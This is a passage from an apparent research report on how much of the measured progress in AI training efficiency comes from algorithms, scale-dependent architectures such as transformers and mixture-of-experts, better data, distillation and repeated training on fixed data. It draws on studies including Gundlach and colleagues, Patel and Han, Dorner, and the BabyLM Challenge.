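Matching is especially vulnerable to errors in estimates of training compute, which many developers don't disclose. At each date it selects the model that seems to have used the least compute, so it tends to select models with underestimated compute. In early versions of Scher's analysis, a few such errors pushed the rate up to 200x. Missing models can also inflate the rate. GPT-4 is the first model in his data to pass the four lowest scores, but weaker models had probably passed some of them already. Because GPT-4 is very large, using it as the starting point makes later reductions in compute look bigger.

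A commenter argued that Scher's result came mainly from two reputedly inefficient models, Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B. When Scher removed both, the median stayed at 16x and the weighted average was 44x. The commenter then withdrew the claim, but still thought that dropping two models had changed the average a lot. He also expected estimates to be too low because they leave out secretive leading developers, whose models may be among the most efficient.

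Differences between developers are a more serious problem for fitting. Ho and colleagues (2024) used an equation in which all developers have equally good methods on any given date. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that this could bias the result either way, because developers decide how much data and compute to use after seeing how well their methods work. If those with the best methods also use the most data, the fit attributes their low losses to the data and underestimates progress. But developers with better methods may need less data to stay ahead. Low losses then appear alongside small datasets, so the fit underestimates the effect of data and overestimates progress by attributing too much of the improvement to the passing of time.

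Whitfill simulated both cases using the dataset sizes and dates from the 2024 paper, with the true rate of progress in the use of data set at 45% a year. The fitted rate was 16.5% a year when the correlation between better methods and more data was 0.5, and 93% when it was -0.5. He warns that the exact numbers depend on his assumption about how much developers differ.

There is some evidence that Ho and colleagues overestimated the rate of progress. They got about 0.04 for b, the scaling law's exponent for data, while controlled experiments give about 0.37. Their calculation divides by b, so using 0.37 would make the exponential growth rate about nine times smaller. A 3x yearly gain would shrink to 3^(1/9), or about 1.13x, and the halving time would rise from eight months to about six years.

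Epoch AI's author, who worked on the 2024 paper, calls this potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal". Whitfill calls his argument very much a first pass, because the exponents could differ for many other reasons. Comparisons of matched models are also evidence against a correction this large. The AlexNet series shows 1.7x a year and doesn't depend on the fitted exponent, although it concerns images. The comparison of GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b suggests at least 2x.

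Distillation usually makes the gain look too large, since estimates count the compute used to train the small model but not the larger model whose outputs it was trained on. Ho, Denain and colleagues left out models they knew to be distilled. Including them gave a rate of 5x instead of 6x, so distillation doesn't seem to explain their result. But developers often don't say whether they used distillation or how much training text came from other models, so some of the remaining models probably benefited from it.

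Developers may also tune models to well-known tests, which raises scores more than general ability. To check for this, Ho, Denain and colleagues made two estimates of each model's ability, one from tests on which leading developers had published scores and one from tests on which they hadn't. Estimates from the first group were 0.12 units higher, equivalent to two to three months of progress by leading models. A difference that small could easily have arisen by chance. The check would miss tuning that raised scores on both groups, such as training on the kinds of problem that most tests contain.

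Post-training makes some estimates too low and others too high. The 2024 estimate covers only pretraining, so it misses later gains. Newer estimates use the scores of finished models but usually count only pretraining compute, so their measured gains from better methods include some of the effect of the uncounted compute. Scher thinks post-training took less than 10% as much compute as pretraining for most of the models he used, though much more for some, such as Grok 4. If he is right, the error from leaving it out is small for the period he studied, but it grows as developers use more compute for post-training.

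Few people have tried to measure gains in post-training. Epoch AI lists an informal figure of 3x a year from Anthropic, which came with no explanation. It also reports that early reasoning models needed about a tenth as much training compute to reach the same scores on some science and mathematics tests. That was a single improvement, so it doesn't give a yearly rate. Reasoning models also use more compute to answer each question. The newer Qwen model in Scher's comparison took less compute to train than its predecessor but more to run, because it wrote much longer answers.

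### Catching up and advancing

These measurements mostly show how quickly developers can catch up with an existing ability. Scher distinguishes this from how quickly better methods raise the best level of ability. Catching up is easier to measure because we can compare the older model's compute with that of its successors. Measuring advances in the best level the same way would require training an old kind of network on an enormous scale to see how much compute it needs to match today's best models.

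The two rates can differ a lot. Developers who are catching up can distill the leading model, copy published methods and aim at a target they know is possible, none of which helps the developer in front. Scher counts distillation as a legitimate part of his 20x, but his figure would be a poor forecast of how quickly the best models would improve if compute stopped growing.

Measuring the compute needed to match an earlier result can also understate what better methods achieve. OpenAI points out that the AlexNet series starts with AlexNet, so the 44x figure excludes the advances that made that accuracy possible. Earlier methods might have needed an impractical amount of compute to reach it. OpenAI thinks new abilities generally represent more conceptual progress than later reductions in the compute needed to reproduce them.

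Ho, Denain and colleagues come closer to measuring the advance, because their main estimate uses models that were among the most capable when they came out. On their scale, the best models improved by 0.55 units a year. They estimate that better methods and data would have added about 0.3 units a year with no growth in compute. That would support claim 4, that gains would continue without such growth, but the calculation assumes that a new method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, which they didn't have enough data to test.

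The evidence for these rates comes from a period when compute was growing. A writer at Epoch AI finds a rate of 10x a year hard to reconcile with how little the design of language models seems to have changed. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so 10x a year implies a nearly millionfold gain between them. A gain that large may reflect improvements in data, or a few methods that save more compute as training runs grow.

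### What a past trend can support

OpenAI declined to say how far its trends would continue. To see what a simple extrapolation would imply, we can apply the Lindy formula from the previous section to orders of magnitude instead of years. If efficiency has already improved by G orders of magnitude, the chance of at least g more is:

P(at least g more) = G/(G + g)

The 22,000x gain that Ho and colleagues extrapolated is about 4.3 orders of magnitude. The formula then gives an 81% chance of another factor of ten and a 59% chance of another factor of a thousand, which is what claim 2 requires. If Whitfill's ninefold correction were right, the past gain would be only about half an order of magnitude, and the chances would fall to about 33% and 14%. These aren't serious forecasts, because the formula has the weaknesses described earlier. But they show why past gains support another factor of ten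 better than another factor of a thousand, and how much the chances depend on measuring those gains correctly.

A large gain can also come just before a hard limit. Simple methods of sorting a list of n items take roughly n² steps, while better methods such as quicksort take about n × log₂(n) on average. For a million items, that is an improvement of about 50,000x, more than the total gain that Ho and colleagues inferred for language models. Mathematicians have proved that no method based on comparing pairs of items can do fundamentally better than n × log₂(n), so it would have been wrong to extrapolate from the first gain to another tenfold gain from such methods.

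Efficiency can keep rising at a steady rate until shortly before it reaches a limit. Suppose that networks of the current kind can become at most a million times as efficient as those of 2012, and that researchers improve them 3x a year. They would reach the limit after about twelve and a half years, but after 11 years the graph would still be a straight line on a logarithmic scale, with less than a sixfold gain left. If each discovery made the next one harder to find, progress would slow well before the limit and give an earlier warning, unless research effort grew quickly enough to compensate. Hernandez and Brown cite a finding that keeping up Moore's law, the regular doubling in the density of computer chips, takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

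Older fields of computing have seen both continued progress and stagnation. Programs for mixed-integer optimisation, which solve problems such as scheduling, doubled in speed every 13 months for 21 years on fixed hardware, a total gain of roughly 700,000x. This case is unusually favourable. Hernandez and Brown knew of no related field with more measured progress over the period, and the head of a company that sells such programs designed the test. A later comparison described by Ho and colleagues found only a 50x gain between about 2001 and 2020, but it used different problems, so the lower figure doesn't prove that progress slowed. Ho and colleagues also cite a survey of more than 100 families of algorithms, in which some improved enormously and many stagnated.

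Algorithmic progress in language models shows no clear sign of slowing so far. Ho and colleagues split their data at the start of each year from 2016 to 2020 and found that progress was much faster after the 2017 split and slightly faster after each of the others. Their data were too sparse to detect modest changes. Later estimates are higher, but they don't establish that progress has sped up, because they cover different abilities and include more of the gains from post-training. All four intervals from 2025 and 2026 in the table contain both 3x and 10x, so measurements this imprecise could miss a fall in the yearly gain from 10x to 3x.

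## Where the measured gains came from

Twenty discoveries that each cut required compute by a factor of 1.5 would together cut it about 3,300-fold. One discovery worth 350x and a few smaller ones worth a combined 10x would do roughly the same. The two histories could produce similar graphs of past efficiency, but they support different forecasts. Twenty discoveries of similar size would give us a fair idea of how often to expect another, but a single very large one would give us little basis for predicting when the next would come. If most of the gain came from better training text, it would count as software progress, but not much of it would be algorithmic progress.

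### Putting old components back

Gundlach and colleagues looked for the causes of these gains through ablation. They replaced one part of a modern system with an older equivalent and measured how much more compute the system then needed. They trained small transformers with 3.6 million parameters on 20 tokens of web text per parameter, which takes a little over 10^15 FLOP. They then compared how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all of them could reach.

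| Older component | Newer component | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling signals after each step of processing | Rescaling them before each step | 1.87x |
| SGD, a simple optimiser | AdamW, which adapts the step size for each parameter | 1.67x |
| Sinusoidal encoding of each token's position | Rotary encoding | 1.44x |
| GeLU, a function applied inside each layer | SwiGLU | 1.17x |
| Older schedules for lowering the learning rate | Cosine schedule | Under 1.05x |

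These gains also overlap. Multiplying the separate estimates for the four components that distinguish an early transformer from a modern one gives 3.55x, but replacing all four at once made a difference of only 1.33x. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that an old component can work worse in a modern model than it did in its original one, so ablating one component at a time exaggerates what each contributed. Even after adding published estimates for changes they didn't test, they could account for less than 100x at small scales, compared with the 22,000x that Ho and colleagues had inferred.

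They then compared transformers with LSTMs to check whether the missing gains appear only with more compute. LSTMs, the leading language networks before 2017, read text one token at a time and carry forward a summary of what came before, while a transformer can look back at every earlier token directly. The transformers had 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and the LSTMs covered a similar range. They tuned the learning rate separately for each kind of network.

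The transformer was 6.3x more efficient than the LSTM at about 10^15 FLOP and 26x more efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. A revised version of the paper gives 7.9x and 29x. The advantages of a modern transformer over an early one and of AdamW over SGD changed little with scale.

### How different slopes produce a growing gain

Gundlach and colleagues fitted a curve of the form L = E + K/C^k to each kind of network, with E set at 1.9:

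Transformer: L = 1.9 + 86.2/C^0.093

LSTM: L = 1.9 + 39.7/C^0.067

The transformer has the larger exponent, so its loss falls faster as compute grows. Suppose an LSTM uses compute C, and a transformer reaches the same loss with a smaller amount, C′. Setting the losses equal gives the efficiency gain:

39.7/C^0.067 = 86.2/C′^0.093

C/C′ ≈ C^0.28/4,200

If the exponents were equal, the power of C would be zero and the gain would be the same at every scale. With these exponents, each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute multiplies the gain by 10^0.28, or about 1.9. As in Byrnes's hypothetical case, this growth requires larger training runs but no new discovery.

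The formula roughly matches the experiments. It implies that reaching a loss of 5.3 takes 8.5 × 10^15 FLOP with an LSTM and 1.2 × 10^15 with a transformer, a 7x gain. Reaching a loss of 4.4 takes 8.4 × 10^17 FLOP with an LSTM and 3.4 × 10^16 with a transformer, a 25x gain. At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the amount of compute that Gundlach and colleagues assign to leading models in 2023, the gain is about 365x. Their own figure is 352x, and they combine it with two smaller contributions.

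| Change | Gain at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | Share of the total on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352x | 72% |
| From the scaling advice of 2020 to Chinchilla's | 3.7x | 16% |
| Other changes | 2.6x | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360x | 100% |

The shares are logarithmic because the gains multiply. The 3.7x comes from a calculation, not from new training runs. Under the 2020 advice, a developer with ten times the compute would use 5.4 times as many parameters but only 1.9 times as much data. Chinchilla's advice is to increase both about equally. The two approaches are nearly equally efficient at 10^18 FLOP but differ more in larger runs, so this gain also depends on scale. The remaining 2.6x includes a factor of two that Gundlach and colleagues took from earlier studies of mixture-of-experts networks, which use only some of their parameters for each token.

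Epoch AI quotes a total of over 20,000x from the same research. The exact figure, 21,400x, comes from the first version of the paper and refers to leading models of 2025, which used around 10^23 FLOP. The first version's figure for 2023 was 6,930x. The 21,400x is therefore higher than the revised total partly because its end date is two years later, which accounts for a factor of about three, and partly because the calculation was revised, which accounts for a factor of about two. It is close to the 22,000x from Ho and colleagues only by coincidence, because their estimate ends in 2023. The revised total is about a sixth of theirs.

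All of these totals assume that the curves hold for five orders of magnitude of compute beyond the study's data. No run used more than about 10^18 FLOP, and Epoch AI puts the LSTM runs below 10^17. Even the 26x figure seems to involve some extrapolation, because an LSTM would need nearly 8 × 10^17 FLOP to match the transformer at that point.

Gundlach and colleagues tested how much the slopes matter by changing the difference between them by 25% in either direction. When they kept the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485x to 35,860x. The changes to transformers and to Chinchilla's proportions still accounted for most of that gain.

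The LSTM slope is also the less reliable of the two. Researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap. Their comparison also leaves out LSTM designs from after 2018. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) reports that one of these, xLSTM, performs about as well as a transformer of the same size when both use their compute optimally. The 352x is therefore the advantage of transformers over the LSTMs of their time, and other designs might have achieved much of it.

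### Larger experiments and newer methods

In *Neural Scaling Universality*, Liu and Gore (2026) argue that features shared by all current language models determine the scaling exponents, which set the slope, so better designs and data can improve only the constants. They allow that a different kind of network might have better exponents.

Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, tested this with much more compute than Gundlach and colleagues used. Their most successful change was to start with a shallow network and add layers partway through training. Networks tend to learn simple patterns first, so a developer can add the extra layers later. They tuned each design separately to avoid favouring either one.

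At 10^20 FLOP, the growing network needed 1.55x less compute than a standard transformer. Chen and colleagues then trained a growing network with 7.4 billion parameters on 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP, eight times the largest budget they had used to fit their curve. Its loss matched the curve's prediction, which put the gain at 1.8x. They project a gain of 2.7x at 10^25 FLOP.

This is good evidence that design can change the slope, because the prediction held outside the range of the fit. But the effect is small. Each tenfold increase in compute raises this gain by about 10% to 15%, compared with about 90% for transformers over LSTMs. The experiment also doesn't include LSTMs, so it can't confirm the 352x figure.

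The 7.4-billion-parameter network also matched a version of GPT-3 on a collection of tests while using about 20x less compute. The growing design accounts for only 1.8x of that. The remaining factor of 11 must come from everything else that changed since 2020, including the training data.

Mixture-of-experts networks may provide a larger scale-dependent gain. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) predicts that a network using about 3% of its experts for each token would be more than 7x as efficient as an ordinary transformer at 10^22 FLOP, and that the advantage would grow in larger runs. Its formula, fitted to configurations with gains below 6x, also accurately predicted the gains of more efficient ones. Estimates of the gain differ considerably. Forethought cites one of 20x at only 10^20 FLOP. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) gives a theoretical account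 in which adding experts can mainly change the constants in the scaling law.

Replacing the 2x that Gundlach and colleagues assumed with 7x would raise their total from 3,360x to nearly 12,000x, much closer to the 22,000x. However, they note that some of the better ways of scaling these networks came after 2023, when their study period ended.

New optimisers seem to give a fixed saving instead. The most prominent is Muon, which adjusts whole blocks of parameters together, whereas AdamW treats each parameter separately. Early comparisons disagreed about whether its advantage persists in larger models. One found that Muon was 2x as efficient at every size from 400 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Another found that the gain was at most 1.4x and shrank to 1.1x at 1.2 billion parameters.

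*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) fitted a scaling law that predicts Muon would do worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters. But with the published constants, the predicted difference in loss is only about 0.002, less than the typical error of either fit.

*Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) suggests that the conflict comes from the choice of settings. With the learning rate and other settings adjusted correctly for each model size, Muon kept an advantage of about 1.4x from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction of Weight Vectors* (2026) reports 1.55x for Muon and 2.01x for an improved version. In *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), the exponents for large runs were nearly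 identical across optimisers, which fits what Gundlach and colleagues found for AdamW and SGD.

Using fewer operations doesn't always save time. *When Does Muon Actually Win* (2026) compared Muon and AdamW by wall-clock time on small models. AdamW did better on language, partly because the standard version of Muon spent over half the training time on its own calculations. This result matters to a developer choosing an optimiser, but it doesn't change how much training compute Muon saves.

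### The case for better data

These comparisons all hold the training text fixed, so they can't measure gains from improving it. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that most of the progress came from better data. He points out that Qwen3 has almost the same architecture and training setup as Llama 2, a much weaker model from 2023. He thinks the main difference is that Qwen3 was trained on more data, and that this data is much closer to the tasks developers use to test their models.

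Millidge also cites the Phi models, which did well for their size after training on carefully chosen data. He adds that two data-labelling companies were each earning roughly $1 billion in revenue, mostly from AI developers. He says his case rests on experience rather than detailed evidence, and proposes testing it by training old and new kinds of model on both old and new data with the same compute.

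Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined seven public model recipes with seven public collections of text, spanning 2019 to 2025, and trained the resulting models with up to 10^19 FLOP. Since loss isn't comparable between models trained on different text, they scored the models on ten fairly easy tests. Newer data gave a gain of 12.0x over the six years, while newer model recipes gave 3.7x.

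The newest data alone gave a 12x gain, and the newest recipe alone gave 3.7x. These would multiply to 44x if they were independent, but using both together gave only about 15x. The improvements overlap, as in the ablation experiments, so the credit can't be divided cleanly. Adding the newest recipe to the newest data gives a further 1.25x, while adding the newest data to the newest recipe gives about 4x. Data contributes more in either order, at this scale and on these tests.

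The measured gains depend heavily on the choice of test. The Pile, a 2020 collection that includes scientific papers, code and legal opinions, did worse than the much smaller collection of web pages from 2019. Patel and Han suspect that such material doesn't help much with multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. They expect tests of coding or problem-solving would give very different numbers.

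Their results are compatible with those of Gundlach and colleagues. The oldest recipe they tested was GPT-2, which is already a transformer, so their comparison doesn't cover the change from LSTMs. The transformer could account for most of the gain since 2012, and data for most of the gain since 2019. Measuring loss on one fixed collection of text would also miss much of the benefit of better data, which may show up mainly in test scores.

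#### Filtering

Much of the improvement in public data comes from filtering out most of the text on the web. Filtering helps small models because junk would use up some of their limited capacity. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) tested whether filtering also helps larger models. They compared a random sample of 670 million tokens from the web with five filtered versions, the strictest of which kept 2.1% of the text.

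The unfiltered sample gave the worst results when compute was low. But for models with 330 million parameters or more, it beat all five filtered versions after enough passes through the text. Large models even benefited from extra documents with their words in random order, perhaps because related words still appeared together. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) had found a similar reversal in models trained on images and captions.

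The gain from filtering therefore shrinks as compute grows, unlike the transformer's, which increases. However, real training runs may be far from the scale at which unfiltered data works better. Mohri and colleagues estimate that using all of a 240-trillion-token collection without filtering could become best at around 10^30 FLOP, about ten thousand times the largest runs today. A larger study cited by Gundlach and colleagues, at 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP, found that most common web collections were within 3x of one another in efficiency, although its creators claimed 10x for their own.

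#### Distillation and synthetic data

Epoch AI considers distillation and synthetic data (training text written by other models) the strongest part of the case that gains came from data, because they can save a lot of compute. But the saving from distillation depends on not counting the compute used to train the teacher. Training DistilBERT and its teacher together took 103% of the compute needed for the teacher alone, so distillation saves compute overall only when many small models share one teacher or developers need the teacher anyway.

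It is hard to say how much of the measured trend comes from distillation and synthetic data. Epoch AI isn't convinced that their effect is large enough to explain it, because some estimates that exclude distilled models and synthetic data as far as possible still find very fast progress.

### Whether algorithms improved at all

Some sceptics hold that algorithms, in the narrow sense of methods for turning a given set of data into ability, have barely improved and probably won't. They think developers instead became more willing and able to run larger experiments, preparing more data and finding ways to keep training going at sizes that once seemed unreasonable.

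Small experiments give this view some support. The four newer transformer components saved only 1.33x when Gundlach and colleagues combined them, and the 3.7x from Patel and Han works out to 1.24x a year. Patel and Han also think research on models was valuable mainly because it made larger amounts of compute usable. As networks grow, training can become unstable or run out of memory, and many well-known innovations prevent these failures. An innovation may therefore have been essential for training larger networks even if its measured efficiency gain was almost zero.

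The sceptics' claim is too strong. At 10^15 FLOP, transformers were already several times as efficient as LSTMs trained on the same data, and the gains from mixture-of-experts networks and Muon are not negligible either. The evidence better supports the weaker claim that most changes since the transformer have saved little compute in small training runs.

### Consequences for the pace of progress

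If scale-dependent methods explain most of the trend, whether gains will continue at the recent rate (claim 3) depends on what we compare future models with. Gundlach and colleagues give an example in which developers train mixture-of-experts transformers with more compute each year and discover nothing new. Efficiency grows by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but doesn't grow at all when measured against ordinary transformers, over which the advantage is a constant 2x. The trend measured against LSTMs could therefore continue indefinitely without any future model being more efficient than today's methods would make it.

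The same explanation weakens claim 4, that gains would continue without growth in compute. Using figures from the first version of the paper, Forethought calculates that methods from 2017 to 2025 improved efficiency 21,400-fold at the compute of leading models, but only 155-fold at a constant 10^18 FLOP. At the constant level, efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every 7.

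Even the slower rate comes almost entirely from the transformer. Without it, the revised gain at 10^18 FLOP is less than 3x, or under 1.2x a year from 2017 to 2023. If this is typical, a legal cap on the size of training runs would hold back AI for longer than a forecast of 3x a year implies.

Forethought also describes how the same findings could support faster progress at fixed compute. If larger budgets make different improvements worthwhile, freezing compute at a much higher level might leave many new methods to find, and the record at 10^18 FLOP would be weak evidence about them. An improvement whose advantage grows with scale is also easier to notice in a large run. For example, even a badly built transformer would easily beat an LSTM with today's compute.

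Researchers may be able to discover a method in small experiments even if it helps only at large scale. Epoch AI's *How Fast Can Algorithms Advance Capabilities* claims that the biggest advances needed a lot of compute to develop and test. A reply on the LessWrong copy of the article objects that the three largest advances the article identifies were first developed at tiny scale. If so, a freeze on compute might reduce the benefit of new methods more than it reduces the chance of finding them.

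The data explanation has nearly opposite consequences. Gains from filtering are greatest in small runs, so they don't depend on growing compute. Epoch AI observes that AI abilities improved over the past year without much growth in training compute. Better data explains this more easily than scale-dependent methods do. But further gains from better data would be continued software progress, not the algorithmic progress that claims 3 and 4 describe.

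Those gains could also run out because most of the collections that Patel and Han tested are selections from the same crawl of the web, and choosing more carefully from a fixed stock of text can improve the data only so far. After that, the pace would depend on new sources, such as experts' work and text written by models. Patel and Han also pass on a suggestion from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, that automated researchers could speed up the search for better data, because they can train models on different selections and see which works best.

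## Experiments on learning more from fixed data

If two networks are trained on the same text and one learns more from it, neither better data nor evolution can explain the difference. Tests on fixed data are therefore the most direct way to find out whether learning methods have become more sample efficient.

"Fixed" can mean several things. Some researchers give every method the same documents. Others fix only the number of words, so a team can also gain by choosing better text. In games, an agent's actions determine what it sees, so two agents that play for the same length of time collect different data. Most of these tests also don't fix compute, so a method can need less data without needing less compute.

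### Games and simulated robots

Dorner (2021), in *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency*, collected published training curves and recorded how much experience each program needed to reach a given score. On 57 Atari games, the experience needed to match DQN, a well-known program from 2015, halved about every 11 months. The halving time for matching other programs was 10 to 18 months. For simulated robots, it was 5 to 24 months when the program received exact positions and speeds, and 4 to 9 months when it saw only images.

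The fastest of these trends can't last. If the trend for a simulated walker had continued, a program would have learned to walk from a single sample within six and a half years. Progress was also uneven. Atari programs barely improved in 2016, then improved quickly in 2017 after researchers began training them to predict the whole range of possible rewards instead of only the average.

Meanwhile, developers were using far more experience. The most ambitious Atari projects went from 200 million frames per game to 90 billion, or from 39 days of play to nearly 48 years at 60 frames a second. (Dorner gives the first figure as 38.6 hours, but the frame count implies days.) The best scores improved about twice as fast with unlimited experience as with only 200 million frames. Dorner suggests that roughly half of the progress came from using more experience.

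Almost all the improvements in sample efficiency came from programs that store their experience and learn from it more than once. Rainbow, a program from 2017, is one example. Other researchers later changed its settings so that it updated its network more often for each new frame. With the same algorithm, it needed less than a tenth as much experience on about half of the games. One such version used 32 times as much compute per sample, so if it needed a tenth of the samples, it used about three times as much compute overall.

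Most of the other improvements added much less compute per sample than that, and the DQN variants that account for most of the Atari trend all used networks of the same size. Some of the Atari gains therefore probably saved compute as well as experience.

The main weakness of the study is that Dorner couldn't retune the older programs. Their developers usually aimed for the highest final score and had little reason to save samples, so part of the trend may reflect a change in researchers' goals.

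### Practising in a learned model of the world

A program can also learn more from each experience by building a model of its environment and practising there. This is the model-based reinforcement learning mentioned earlier, and it works as follows:

1. The agent acts in the real environment and stores what it saw, what it did, what reward it got and what happened next.
2. A network learns from these records to predict the next situation and reward for any action.
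3. Starting from a stored situation, the agent tries actions it didn't take at the time, and the network predicts their results.
4. The agent adjusts its behaviour using these imagined results as if they were real.
5. It returns to the real environment, where its new behaviour brings it into unfamiliar situations and exposes mistakes in the model.

Suppose an agent has 100,000 steps of real experience. From the situation at each step, it imagines 20 different sequences of five steps, which gives it 10 million steps of practice, or 100 for every real one. The imagined steps let the agent work out the consequences of facts it already has about the environment, though they add no new ones. For instance, an agent that has learned how far it can jump can practise crossing gaps it has never reached.

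Each imagined step takes computation, and mistakes accumulate. If the model predicts each step correctly 95% of the time, a five-step sequence is entirely right 77% of the time, but a 50-step sequence only 8% of the time. An agent that practises in a faulty model may learn tricks that work only there. The remedies Dorner describes include imagining only short sequences that start from real situations and penalising sequences that stray too far from the model's training data.

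By 2021, these methods had produced strong results on simulated robots and on Atari with very little experience, but they couldn't yet match DQN's score across all 57 games. EfficientZero V2, the program in the earlier forecast about learning to drive, belongs to this family.

Ordinary pretraining of language models has no direct equivalent of step 5, because the text already exists and the model doesn't choose what comes next. A developer with a fixed collection of text has to find other ways to get more out of it. Dorner expects slower progress for agents that also learn from fixed recordings and can't explore.

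### Training on a child's number of words

The BabyLM Challenge is a yearly competition to train the best language model on at most 100 million words, roughly what a child has heard by the age of 12. A harder track allows 10 million. The organisers' text for 2025 included 29 million words of speech to children, 26 million of children's stories, 20 million of film subtitles and 15 million from a simplified version of Wikipedia. Teams may use their own text instead, so the competition limits the number of words without fixing which text they come from.

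*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports that the most consistent gains in the first round, in 2023, came from modified architectures, new training objectives, careful preparation of the text and searches for better settings. The 2024 winner, GPT-BERT, learned from the same text in two ways. It predicted the next token, as most language models do, and filled in hidden words using the text on both sides of them.

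*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that changes to architecture and training were again the most effective. The winners included a mixture-of-experts network and a diffusion model, which learns to restore damaged text instead of writing from left to right. The most popular idea, a curriculum in which the model sees its training material in a planned order, such as from easy to hard, was not among the most effective.

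In 2024, making repeated passes through the text had raised scores, which favoured teams with more compute. The organisers therefore limited the 2025 models to a billion words in total, or ten passes through 100 million. Some entries in the 10-million-word track still beat the baselines, which included the previous winner's method. Training compute only partly predicted which entries did best. Both results suggest that the gains didn't come only from using more compute.

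Training on images as well as text has helped less than one might expect if words get much of their meaning from the senses. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reports that the organisers added a dataset of images and text that year, but no entry beat the organisers' own models trained on it. Multimodal models were still difficult to train in 2025.

In *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) announced a new track for English, Dutch and Chinese. BLiMP, one of the BabyLM competition's tests, gives a model pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail and checks whether it assigns the correct one a higher probability. Guessing would score 50%. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the best English score posted by early May 2026 was 80.75%, in the track that allows 100 million words.

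*Qwenfant* (Edman and Fraser, 2026) describes an entry that ranked first in the new multilingual track when they submitted it, 11 points above their baseline. They had a large language model summarise the English text and translate it. That model had learned from far more text than a child hears, so some of the 11 points may come from knowledge that wasn't in the original text. The result is good evidence that rewriting data helps, but it isn't a clean test of learning more from a fixed amount of data.

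Wilcox (2025) concludes from the first round that models don't yet learn language the way humans do, but can learn robust generalisations about it from a human-sized dataset, so learning grammar doesn't require trillions of words.

BabyLM has narrowed the gap with people mainly on grammar rather than general competence. Charpentier and colleagues hoped to replace some of the tests with ones that explain a task in the prompt, but found that the models had seen too little data to learn reliably that way. They cite research in which the parts of a network needed for learning from prompts developed only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. People can follow instructions after far fewer words.

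### Repeating text and combining networks

The simplest way to get more from a fixed collection of text is to train on it more than once. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 result by Muennighoff and colleagues that up to four passes are nearly as good as the same amount of new text. Four passes through 100 million tokens take the same number of operations as one pass through 400 million, so saving data this way requires almost no extra compute. After about four passes, the benefit fades quickly.

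In the experiments on 200 million tokens described earlier, Kim and colleagues found that a network trained in the standard way eventually memorises its text and gets worse at predicting anything else. The lowest loss they could reach by adjusting the number of passes and the size of the network was 3.75. With much stronger penalties on large parameter values, loss kept falling as networks grew, towards an estimated limit of 3.43. Combining many large networks lowered the estimated limit to 3.17.

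The 5.17x data saving reported earlier is for this last limit. The best system they actually trained averaged the predictions of five networks with 1.4 billion parameters each, and standard training would have needed 3.75 times as much text to match it. Their rule for such groups implies that each network made 16 passes over the text. If so, training all five took about 11,000 times as many operations as training one network of the recommended size for one pass.

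Averaging the outputs of several networks helps because networks with different random starts learn different patterns from the same text. Three averaged networks of 300 million parameters each did better than the estimated limit for a single network of any size. A single network can also be trained to get most of this benefit. Kim and colleagues had eight such networks generate new text, then trained one fresh network of the same size on a mixture of that text and the original. Its loss was 3.36, compared with 3.32 for the group of eight and 3.57 for the best network of that size trained alone.

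More surprisingly, a network also improved by learning from a single teacher of its own size. The teacher was trained only on the original 200 million tokens, so its output contained no new information about the world. One theory is that the student combines the patterns its teacher learned with those it learns from its own random starting point, much as a group of networks does. The training data must still include the original text, since models trained only on other models' output can deteriorate.

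The same approach produced a larger gain in mathematics. Kim and colleagues further trained an existing 3-billion-parameter model on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. Eight copies, each trained on that text repeatedly, averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests. A single model trained in the default way on the full 73 billion tokens scored 39.2%. The researchers describe this as a 17.5x gain in data efficiency.

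Part of that gain came from correcting a poor setting. Before any repetition or averaging, using a smaller batch of text for each update raised the average score from 30.6% to 34.5%. The 73-billion-token model didn't get this correction. The extra compute may have been small, though, because eight models would process as many tokens as the single large run if each read its 4 billion tokens a little over twice.

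#### Turning one training run into many models

The NanoGPT Slowrun contest gives everyone the same 100 million tokens and doesn't limit compute. In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) report that eight separate networks of 1.8 billion parameters, each trained for 32 passes over the data, already needed about a tenth as much text as the contest's ordinary baseline. Their own method starts from the observation that training every network from scratch wastes compute.

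The researchers instead raise and lower the learning rate every two passes. A high rate pushes the network towards a new solution, and a low rate lets it settle there. They then save a copy. After the first few cycles, each new copy also learns from the predictions of the one before it. These predictions contain more information than the text alone, because they show which wrong answers were nearly right. Finally, the researchers use a small amount of separate text to decide how to weight each copy's predictions.

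With 960 passes in total, the data saving rose from about 10x to 12.9x. Those passes took about 74 times as many operations as a network of the same size would need to read 12.9 times as much fresh text once.

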